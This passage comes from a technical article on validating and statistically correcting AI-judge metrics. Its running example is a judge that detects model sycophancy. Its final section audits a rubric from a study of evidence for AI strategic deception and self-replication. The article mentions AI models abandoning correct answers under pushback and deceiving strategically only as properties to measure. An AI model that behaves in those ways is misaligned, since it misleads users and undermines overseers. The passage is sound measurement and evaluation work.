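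Researchers don't have to settle that question before they start measuring. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged temperature by touch, and adopted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch and gave more regular results. A theory explaining why it worked came later, when touch was no longer the standard. Measuring sycophancy may or may not lead to a similar theory. One experiment would be to train a model to stop giving up correct answers and then check whether it also praises weak work less. A common disposition becomes more plausible if the behaviours consistently change together under different kinds of training, and less plausible if each can change without the others.

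## Correcting reported rates for the metric's own errors

A judge that tracks sycophancy can still report the wrong rate. The example judge reports 7.8% when the raters find 5.0%. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the second figure from the first, but only if those error rates apply to the replies being judged.

### What random and systematic errors do to a result

A judge's scores from 0 to 10 can contain both random error and systematic error, such as two extra points for every apology, and the two affect results differently.

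| Result | Effect of random error in the scores | Effect of systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Right on average, but less precise | Too high or too low, however many replies the judge scores |
| Difference between two models | Right on average, but harder to detect | None if both models have the same error; otherwise a false difference |
| Correlation with another metric | Closer to zero | None if the error is constant; otherwise it can raise or lower the correlation |

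The first row doesn't apply to yes-or-no labels. If 5% of replies were sycophantic and a judge mislabeled a random 10% of all replies, it would flag 14% as sycophantic. The mistakes don't cancel because there are 19 times as many non-sycophantic replies to mislabel. A reported rate therefore needs correcting even when the judge's mistakes are random.

### How noise weakens a correlation

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the things scored, not from noise. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how low reliability weakens, or attenuates, a correlation:

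observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first metric × reliability of second metric).

If two metrics have a true correlation of 0.90 but reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, their observed correlation will be about 0.90 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or 0.67. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities corrects for this. In the invented matrix of 40 models, the judge's and the program's sycophancy scores correlate at 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.92, so the corrected correlation is 0.66.

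The formula assumes that the two metrics' errors are independent. The judge's errors in scoring sycophancy and over-refusal are not, because the same apologies can raise both scores. The formula would raise their correlation from 0.45 to 0.51, even though part of the 0.45 already comes from using the same judge for both.

The correction is also unstable when reliability is low. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of how hard images are for a classifier to learn, each averaged over two training runs, separately for each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was greater than 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, so the formula divided by very small numbers.

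Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. This tends to correct too little, which is safer than correcting too much. In simulations with 500 items, this method more than halved the mean squared error compared with leaving the correlation uncorrected.

### Estimating a judge's repeatability

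To estimate how much of a judge's variation is noise, an evaluator can run it several times on the same replies. Let *K* be the number of runs, *W* the average variance among repeated scores for one reply, and *B* the variance of the replies' average scores multiplied by *K*. Then

reliability of one run = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*K* − 1)*W*).

With three runs, *B* = 8 and *W* = 1, the reliability of a single run is 7/10, or 0.7. Averaging the three runs raises it to 3 × 0.7/(1 + 2 × 0.7), or about 0.88. Correcting a correlation requires the reliability of the scores used to compute it, so a correlation based on single runs needs 0.7.

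Repeatability differs greatly between judges and tasks. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. The judges' self-agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and even the most consistent judge repeated its verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in three runs for 94% of items at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

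At that setting, rerunning the judge shows little about how it would respond to slightly different instructions. Li and Ni had the same problem with benchmark questions, where rerunning a prompt gave identical answers. They instead varied the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options, and found that a single version of the prompt measured question difficulty with a reliability of at most 0.65. An evaluator can likewise reword the judge's instructions without changing the definition.

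A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that almost always repeat their verdicts but strongly favour whichever reply comes first. The sycophancy judge mislabelled 50 of the 200 paired exchanges, but rerunning it changed only 3% of its labels, so most of its errors are systematic.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

For a yes-or-no judge, sensitivity and specificity are enough to correct the average effect of both kinds of error on a rate. As shown earlier, a judge reports sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*) when the true rate is *x*. Solving for *x* gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

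true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Subtracting the judge's 4% false positive rate from the reported rate of 7.8% leaves 3.8%, and dividing that by the judge's Youden's J of 0.76 gives a corrected rate of 5.0%. For this judge, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below about 17% and too low when it is above.

Now suppose the judge labels 10,000 new replies from the same model and again flags 7.8%. The usual 95% interval for that figure is 7.3% to 8.3%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. It accounts only for the luck of which replies were in the sample. The corrected rate also depends on error rates estimated from the 1,000 labelled replies, so its variance has three parts:

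variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *x*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)².

Here *p* is the reported rate, *n* is the number of new replies, *x* is the corrected rate, *a* is the sensitivity and *b* is the specificity. The calibration set, which has both judge and rater labels, contains *m*₀ = 950 non-sycophantic replies and *m*₁ = 50 sycophantic ones. The resulting interval is about 3.1% to 6.9%. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for language-model judges and add small-sample adjustments, which change the interval to about 3.2% to 7.0%.

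About 71% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, 15% from sensitivity and 14% from the new replies. Running the judge on 100,000 replies instead of 10,000 would only narrow the interval to 3.3–6.7%. A more precise estimate requires more labeled replies.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test cases and 200 labelled ones. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few base rates. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every base rate. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time for six models, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

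With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The correction also works for more than two categories. The evaluator estimates how often the judge gives each label to cases that belong in each category, then inverts that table of probabilities. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme verdicts when rating 1,000 papers. On average, it rated 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced the estimate to 265. The number of error rates to estimate grows with the square of the number of categories, so a 0-to-10 scale would need far more labeled cases than a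 yes-or-no judge.

### When one model's error rates don't fit another

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new replies as on the labelled ones. Poor selectivity can break this assumption. In the earlier comparison of two models with a true rate of 5%, the judge reported 18.7% for the second, because half of that model's other replies were warranted changes of mind. Applying the first model's error rates gives (18.7 − 4)/0.76, or 19.3%, which is further from the true 5% than the uncorrected 18.7%.

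| Rate of sycophancy (95% interval) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Reported by the judge | 7.8% (7.3–8.3%) | 18.7% (17.9–19.5%) |
| Corrected with the first model's error rates | 5.0% (3.1–6.9%) | 19.3% (16.1–22.6%) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 5.0% (3.1–6.9%) | 5.0% (1.3–8.7%) |
| Corrected after setting aside wrong first answers | 5.0% (3.9–6.1%) | 5.0% (4.1–5.9%) |

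Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula for this error. If an evaluator corrects model A's rate with model B's error rates, then with plenty of data the result will be wrong by

[*x* × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − *x*) × (difference in specificity)] / J,

where *x* is A's true rate, each difference is A's figure minus B's, and J is B's. The judge's specificity is 96% on the first model and 84.5% on the second, so the error is 0.95 × 0.115/0.76, or about 14 points. For rare behaviours, specificity matters far more. A drop of the same size in sensitivity would have caused an error of less than one point.

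Dividing by J also magnifies false differences. When training only stopped a model from apologising, the reported rate fell from 8.6% to 5.2%. Correcting both figures with the same error rates would turn this false improvement into a larger one, from 6.1% to 1.6%.

Fiedler found the same problem with real models. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. One judge, Mistral Large, recognised 99% of Qwen's correct responses in biology but only 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores with Qwen's error rates, as someone might when comparing a new model with one they had already validated.

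| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points (95% interval) | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, the shared correction showed the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful because J for Gemma was only 0.09. In mathematics, the judge seemed to treat the two models similarly, yet the shared correction showed a clear difference between models that were practically tied.

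Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the difference in J could be zero, but warns that passing this check is not enough. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is better, because changes in opposite directions can cancel in J. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 64% on Gemma and 80% on Qwen, while its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 21 points ahead when its true lead was about one point.

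The most general remedy is to label replies from every model. This is expensive, since ten models would take 10,000 labels at the rate used here. Once the error rates have proved stable across a group of models, an evaluator can reuse them with more confidence, but showing that they are stable also requires paying for labels. A retrained model counts as a new one.

Estimating error rates separately for each type of case can take much less work. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping replies by a feature that affects the judge, such as length, correcting each group separately, and combining the results. For questions about capitals, a program with the answer key can set aside every exchange in which the model's first answer was wrong. None of those exchanges are sycophantic by definition, and they include all the warranted changes of mind. On the remaining exchanges, the judge's specificity is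 about 99% for both models.

The last row of the table of rates shows the result, assuming that all the plain cases began with a correct answer. Both estimates are right and both intervals are narrower, with no new labels. But this corrects only for differences between models that the groups capture. If the second model also apologises more, the metric's error rates within each group will differ for that model too, and the evaluator will still need some labels from it to detect this.

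### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another approach, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. It measures the judge's average error directly instead of modelling the judge's error rates. In the 1,000 labelled replies, the judge flagged 7.8% and the raters 5.0%, so the judge's rate was 2.8 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from its rate on the new replies gives 7.8 − 2.8 = 5.0%. The same calculation works for average scores on any scale.

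A refinement called PPI++ starts from the raters' own rate and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the change in the judge's rate:

estimate = raters' rate + λ × (judge's rate on new replies − judge's rate on labelled replies).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and 0 ignores the judge. The method uses the λ that minimises the variance, and in this example that λ is about 0.46. The methods below all give an estimate of 5.0%, but with different precision.

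| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.1–6.9% |
| Raters' 1,000 labels alone | 3.6–6.4% |
| PPI | 3.6–6.4% |
| PPI++ | 3.9–6.1% |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and doesn't use the 5% rate of sycophancy among the labelled replies. That rate is informative about the new replies when the labelled ones are a random sample from the same population.

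In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that under this condition PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. With yes-or-no labels, PPI++ has the smallest variance possible without further assumptions. In their simulations of 2,000 cases each, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%.

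They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated 10% of the votes as labelled, or 41 to 49 per comparison. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. PPI++ is clearly the better correction here, but applying the usual formula to the labelled votes alone gives a width of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges were so weak that they added essentially nothing.

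Lee and colleagues compared their own correction with using human labels alone and reached a similar result. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before Rogan-Gladen can beat the labels alone, even with unlimited new cases and a base rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval. At a base rate of 5%, the sycophancy judge's specificity would have to rise from 96% to about 98% for the correction to beat the labels.

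With enough labels, PPI++ should do no worse than the raters' labels alone. Its gain depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the raters', which is 0.38 for the sycophancy judge. The judge's 10,000 labels therefore add as much precision as about 530 more labels from raters. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and calls judges below 0.2 too poor to use. The sycophancy judge falls just short of the 0.4 threshold. Arawjo's software also does not apply PPI with fewer than 15 human labels.

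Arawjo's simulations also show why the correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with raters. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false positives when comparing conditions were most likely when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge's scores contain little random noise, so even a small bias towards one condition becomes statistically significant.

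Rogan-Gladen is better than PPI or PPI++ when the base rate has changed but the judge's error rates haven't. In the earlier example, training reduced sycophancy from 5% to 0.5% and the reported rate fell to 4.4%. If the evaluator has only the old labels, Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 0.5%, while PPI gives 1.6% and PPI++ gives 3.4%, because both assume that the old labels represent the new replies. But the Rogan-Gladen interval runs from zero to about 2.2%, so it can't show whether any sycophancy remains.

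The same difference matters if the evaluator added sycophantic replies to the calibration set. PPI would need weights to correct for them, but Rogan-Gladen would not, provided the added replies were typical sycophantic ones. Adding replies that only look sycophantic would bias both methods' estimates, because it lowers the measured specificity.

Fiedler shows that if PPI++ corrects one model's rate using another model's labels, the only value of λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which makes it equivalent to Rogan-Gladen. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead in mathematics at −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value of +0.3. In biology it got the direction right but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value of 4.8. The biology error may have come from an unlucky sample of labelled questions, since PPI++ relies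 heavily on them when the judge is weak.

For most evaluations, the best plan is to label a random sample of each model's replies and use PPI++. Rogan-Gladen is a reasonable fallback when fresh labels are unavailable and there is independent evidence that the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

### What no correction repairs

Every method described here estimates how often the raters would apply the label. If the raters wrongly label 10 extra replies sycophantic, as in the earlier example, they report a rate of 6%, and the corrected rate will also be close to 6%. More labels of the same quality would narrow the interval around the wrong number. The evaluator could correct the raters' labels the same way as the judge's, but would need a better set of labels to compare them with.

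Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats human labels as the truth. When people can reasonably disagree about a target, such as excessive praise, the evaluator first has to decide whether to estimate the majority's verdict or the share of people who would object.

A correction can't fix a badly chosen target either. The definition used here excludes cases in which a user supplies a forged document, so 5.0% is the rate without them. If the evaluator is worried about those cases, even a perfect judge and perfect raters would produce the wrong figure. Similarly, Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that if simulated users behave unlike real ones, several judges can agree perfectly about how an agent performed with them and still be wrong about how it would perform with people. The error is in the conversations, so comparing the judges' labels with human labels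 of the same conversations won't reveal it.

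## Reporting a validated metric and checking someone else's report

A reader who sees only a corrected rate of 5.0% can't tell whether the evaluator measured the judge's error rates on this model, took them from tests on another, or assumed them. A validation report should give enough detail for someone else to redo the calculation. The table gives an example for the sycophancy judge, using the invented figures from earlier sections.

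| Item | Entry for the sycophancy judge |
|---|---|
| Procedure | Exact judge model and full prompt; scores from 0 to 10; flags at 6 or above; one run per exchange |
| Target | The model gives a correct answer, the user objects without evidence or argument, and the next reply no longer gives that answer as the model's own. Praise, opinions and forged evidence are outside the scope. |
| Reference labels | Raters with an answer key, working independently and without seeing the judge's labels. Agreement between raters: not measured. |
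| Counts | 50 sycophantic replies: 40 flagged, 10 missed. 950 others: 38 flagged, 912 not flagged. |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 80% (67–89%); specificity 96% (94.6–97.1%) |
| Look-alikes | Warranted changes of mind: 30 of 100 flagged, specificity 70% (60–78%). Plain cases: 8 of 850 flagged. Role-play and clarified questions: not tested. |
| Models | Specificity 96% on the first model and 84.5% on the second |
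| Response to edits | Whether the user is right: 50 points. Apology: 22. Certain user: 10. Double length: 2 (−1 to +5). Bulleted list: 0, but 11% of labels changed, against 3% when the judge simply ran again. |
| Rates | First model: 7.8% flagged, 5.0% corrected (3.9–6.1%). Second model: 18.7% flagged, 5.0% corrected (4.1–5.9%). Both corrections set aside exchanges with a wrong first answer. |
| Conditions | Short English exchanges about settled facts; models that give in 5% to 25% of the time |

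The four counts are the most useful entry because readers can use them to work out how often a flag would be right at any other base rate, as long as the error rates stay the same. Accuracy alone is not enough to calculate this. Publishing the replies with both labels is even better, because readers can then sort the errors by features the evaluator did not consider.

The report should also list what nobody has tested. For instance, if nobody has measured how well the raters agree with one another, a reader can't tell whether the judge's kappa of 0.60 is poor or close to the best possible with this definition.

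### Wording that fits the evidence

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim about the judge. The table pairs a common overclaim with the strongest claim the example's evidence supports.

| Evidence | Overclaim | Strongest supported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on one sample | "The judge detects sycophancy with 95% accuracy." | "The judge agreed with our raters on 95.2% of these 1,000 replies and caught 40 of the 50 sycophantic ones." |
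| Look-alikes | "The judge rarely raises a false alarm." | "The judge flagged 4% of non-sycophantic replies, but 30% of those in which the model rightly changed its mind." |
| Edited pairs | "Length doesn't affect the judge." | "Doubling the length raised the flag rate by 2 points, and we can't rule out a rise of 5." |
| Scores for 40 released models | "An independent metric confirms that the judge measures sycophancy." | "Across these models, the judge's scores correlated at 0.60 (0.35 to 0.77) with those of a program." |
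| Models changed on purpose | "The judge tracks sycophancy." | "The judge responds to sycophancy in models of this kind, but it understates changes and also responds to apologies." |
| Raters' labels from two models | "The second model is more than twice as sycophantic." | "Both models give in about 5% of the time, and any difference is probably under 1.5 points." |

"Responds to" is a causal claim, so it needs the experiment in which developers or evaluators change how often a model gives in. The correlation across 40 models can't support it, however high. "Models of this kind" also needs a definition that names the models and the range of rates.

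None of this evidence supports the claim that "the model is sycophantic", which describes a general disposition. Calling the judge "validated" without stating what use the evaluator validated it for is nearly as bad.

### Setting criteria before the study

FDA asks drug developers to write a protocol before they start validating a procedure. The protocol gives the procedure's purpose, the properties to test and the criteria for success on each. A validation report then summarises the results.

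The purpose determines the criteria. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare models, and decides that differences in how often they rightly change their minds may create a false gap of at most 2 percentage points. In the two models compared earlier, warranted changes make up 10.5% and 50% of the non-sycophantic replies. If the judge flags a share *f* of warranted changes and 0.9% of plain cases, then

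false gap = 0.95 × (0.50 − 0.105) × (*f* − 0.009).

The false gap stays under 2 points only if *f* is at most about 6%. The judge flags 30% of warranted changes, so it fails this criterion and produces a false gap of 10.9 points (7.8% versus 18.7%). An evaluator who chose the criterion after seeing the results might well have required an overall specificity of 95%, which the judge meets.

If the judge fails, the evaluator can keep it, add the program that sets aside wrong first answers, and validate both together as one procedure.

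The protocol should also say whether the estimate or the whole confidence interval has to meet the criterion. If the whole 95% interval for *f* must lie below 6%, a judge tested on 100 look-alikes passes only if it flags at most one of them. It is then clear at the planning stage that 100 look-alikes are too few for a judge with a true rate of, say, 3%.

FDA's guideline also states that the validation should reflect the number of repeat measurements that go into a routine result, a rule AI evaluators could easily overlook. If the published rates will come from a majority vote over three runs of the judge, error rates measured on single runs describe a different procedure.

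### Revalidating after a change

A validated procedure may need partial or full revalidation when something changes, and FDA makes the extent depend on which properties the change affects. When a different laboratory takes over, FDA expects some revalidation, a comparison on representative samples, or a justification for doing neither. For a judge, the main changes are these:

| Change | What to check again |
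|---|---|
| New version of the judge model, or a reworded prompt | Error rates on the stored labelled replies, and the response to edits |
| New cut-off | Error rates on labelled replies that played no part in choosing it |
| New language or subject matter | Everything, with new labels |
| New generation of tested models, or a retrained one | Error rates on newly labelled replies from those models |
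| New use, such as selecting training data instead of comparing models | The criteria first, then any property that the old ones didn't cover |
| New team or new raters | Agreement between the old and new raters on the same replies |

Changing the judge creates much less work than changing the models under test. The raters' labels describe the replies, so they remain correct when the judge changes, and an evaluator can test a new judge overnight on the same 1,000 labeled replies. A new model writes new replies, which somebody has to label.

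Companies can also update a hosted model without the evaluator noticing. Laboratories regularly run a system suitability test to check that a procedure still performs as it should. Similarly, an evaluator could rerun the judge on the 200 paired exchanges before each use. Rerunning it earlier changed 3% of the labels, so about six should change by chance. If twenty change, the judge has probably changed.

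### Official guidance

The most directly relevant official document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It asks evaluators to compare a judge's outputs with human judgements on a representative sample, check the judge's bias and calibration, record the versions and settings they used, and keep the judge's logs. It also suggests using several judges and prediction-powered inference, the correction method described in the previous section. It warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to choose targets that are easy for a machine to score.

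This is sensible advice, but a weak judge could satisfy it. The document doesn't require a minimum number of labels, separate error rates or tests with look-alikes. A representative sample will contain few sycophantic replies and few look-alikes, so the example judge would look excellent. NAAIMES also states that using the same criteria and graders ensures that evaluators are comparing the outputs and not differences in how they are judged. That is too optimistic, because one judge can have different error rates on different models, as the two models in the example show.

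The document mostly concerns capability tests. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't formally cover sycophancy. But its advice on judges applies equally well to propensity evaluations. A footnote adds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be sound on their own terms (internal validity), hold up outside the test (external validity) and be reproducible.

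American guidance is less settled. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. It was open for public comment until the end of March. NAAIMES builds on it and was still citing the draft in July. Adoption of NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to validate a metric.

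NIST AI 800-3 describes statistical models for the uncertainty in benchmark scores, with data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until 6 October, sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own assessments. NIST is also preparing proposals for formal standards on documentation and on testing.

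### Community reporting formats

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, collects results that others have published. One of its projects, Every Eval Ever, is a shared format for recording evaluation runs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines records in this format with automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks. Its reporting framework has places to report a benchmark's validity and the validation of its scoring.

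The software then calculates four signals for readers:

- whether the record includes the settings needed to rerun the evaluation
- how many of 28 documentation fields contain information
- who reported the result
- whether scores from different sources or setups are comparable

None of these signals shows whether a judge's labels are right. Reuel and colleagues say that their completeness score reflects adequacy, not rigour. A card can show how an evaluator configured a judge, which readers need in order to check the judge, but they also need its error rates.

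The median completeness across 635 benchmarks was 10.7%, and the field for a link to a preregistration was empty for all of them. Reuel and colleagues take this as a sign that documentation is thin. It probably is, but only 211 of the benchmarks had an automatically generated description, so many fields would have been empty for the other two-thirds whatever the benchmarks' developers had published. Comparing the settings reported by model developers and outside evaluators is more informative. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

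*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate, similarly named format for short evaluation summaries. The format focuses on reproducibility, accessibility and accountability.

### What to keep when labels are scarce

The argument against a full validation report is the work it takes. The example uses 1,000 labelled replies from each of two models and 200 paired exchanges. At a minute each, one rater would need about 37 hours and three raters about 110 between them, not counting the time to check the edited versions. Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluators have rarely used long forms, partly because filling them in duplicates work done for other documents. Their format therefore accepts partial records. NAAIMES leaves open which steps an evaluator with few resources should put first.

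The definition, the prompt, the conditions and the list of untested look-alikes need no labels and take an afternoon to write. Once any labels exist, an evaluator can compute the four counts without further labeling. Measuring how the judge responds to edits also takes fairly little work, because raters only have to confirm that an edit hasn't changed the correct label.

With only 200 labels, it would be reasonable to use half on 50 sycophantic exchanges and their twins, and half on a random sample from the model under test. A program with the answer key can find candidates for the first half by looking for correct answers that change to wrong ones. If the judge performed as before, its specificity on look-alikes would be 70%, with an interval of 56% to 81%, which is enough to reveal a serious problem.

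The random half is mainly useful for finding surprises. If raters found five sycophantic replies among the 100, the interval for the true rate would run from 2% to 11%, which is too wide for the evaluator to claim that one model is better than another. The evaluator can leave comparisons across dozens of models for later, along with separate error rates for models they don't intend to compare.

Most readers will want something shorter than even this reduced report. The plain-language view in Evaluation Cards has three fixed fields, which suit a judge well:

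- **What it measures:** how often a model gives up a correct factual answer when a user objects without evidence.
- **Main caveat:** it also flags 30% of the cases in which the model rightly changes its mind.
- **Intended for:** comparing models after setting aside wrong first answers.

### A rubric for other people's evaluations

Readers often have to assess many studies that follow no common template. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) developed a scoring rubric for such cases in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They wanted to know how good the evidence is that AI systems have properties that could stop developers from predicting or steering them, such as strategic deception or the ability to copy themselves.

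The rubric adapts the framework by Salaudeen and colleagues described earlier. It rates a study on three kinds of validity: construct validity (does the test measure the property?), content validity (does it cover the whole property?) and external validity (would the result hold in real use?). Each kind is rated "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". To be rated "reasonable" on construct validity, a study must define the property precisely, distinguish it from neighbouring ones, and address other explanations such as memorisation.

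Fixed rules turn the three scores into a verdict on the study. If any score is "insufficient", the study's evidence is "speculative". Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" scores make the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study found evidence against it. In all other cases, the property is "weakly" plausible or implausible. Further rules combine the verdicts for each property. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

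Three of the authors scored 19 studies, some for more than one property, giving 25 study-property pairs. No pair got "reasonable" for external validity, and only one did for content validity. Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Self-replication was rated speculative because its two studies disagreed, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was rated weakly implausible. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. If so, such a property will seldom score as highly plausible on the rubric, even if models have it.

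### Auditing the rubric

The rubric is also a measuring instrument, though people apply it to studies rather than to a model's replies, so we can check the rubric with the items in the template for the sycophancy judge.

| Item | What Uuk and colleagues provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Written criteria for every score | A sharp boundary for "caution", which most studies received |
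| Reference labels | A majority vote of three authors | Raters from outside the project |
| Counts | All 225 individual ratings | Nothing |
| Error rates | None, because no independent standard of plausibility exists | A comparison of the validity scores with those of outside experts |
| Response to irrelevant features | None | Scores for the same studies with their results hidden or reversed |
| Uncertainty | Agreement statistics, and verdicts under stricter and more lenient scoring | Verdicts under other rules for combining scores |
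| Conditions | Influential studies found by August 2025, on models released by mid-2025 | Newer models, and a systematic selection of studies |
| Criteria set in advance | The full rubric and rules | Evidence that the authors fixed them before scoring |

The paper acknowledges most of these gaps. It calls its rules a transparent decision procedure, not a validated instrument, and explains that validating them would require knowing how plausible loss of control is. But that argument applies only to the final verdicts. Measurement specialists could score the same studies for construct validity without any view on loss of control.

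The raters also weren't fully independent. They scored separately, but language models had listed possible problems with each study, and no strict rule kept the raters from seeing these lists before scoring. Seeing the same lists could have made them agree more than they otherwise would have.

All three raters gave the same score in 45 of 75 cases, and two of the three agreed in all but one of the rest. But Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.24. The paper attributes this partly to how common "caution" was, and also reports a Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed for lopsided ratings, of 0.67.

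Judging by the individual ratings, the low figure seems more informative. The agreed score was "caution" in 63 of the 75 cases, so rating every study "caution" would match the agreed scores 84% of the time. The three raters matched them 86% of the time on average, even though their own votes determined those scores. Of the 45 unanimous scores, 43 were "caution", and ten of the 12 agreed scores other than "caution" came from two-to-one votes.

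Those 12 scores determine which studies count as strong or speculative. The only "highly implausible" verdict, from a study of situational awareness, depends on two scores of "reasonable", each given by a vote of two to one. Two studies of strategic deception were each one vote short of "highly plausible". One different vote could therefore have changed the paper's finding that no study provides strong evidence for any of the properties.

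The sensitivity analysis also contains a mistake. Under lenient scoring, the overall verdict is that strategic deception is highly plausible. Under the paper's rules, that verdict isn't allowed if any study provides at least weak evidence against strategic deception, and one study does, no matter how leniently the raters score it.

The verdict for strategic deception as a whole is more secure. Even if one of the two studies had gained its extra vote, the study on the other side would still have ruled out "highly plausible". Readers can work this out because Uuk and colleagues published every rating. If they had reported only the majority scores and an AC1 of 0.67, the raters would have seemed much better at telling strong studies from weak ones.
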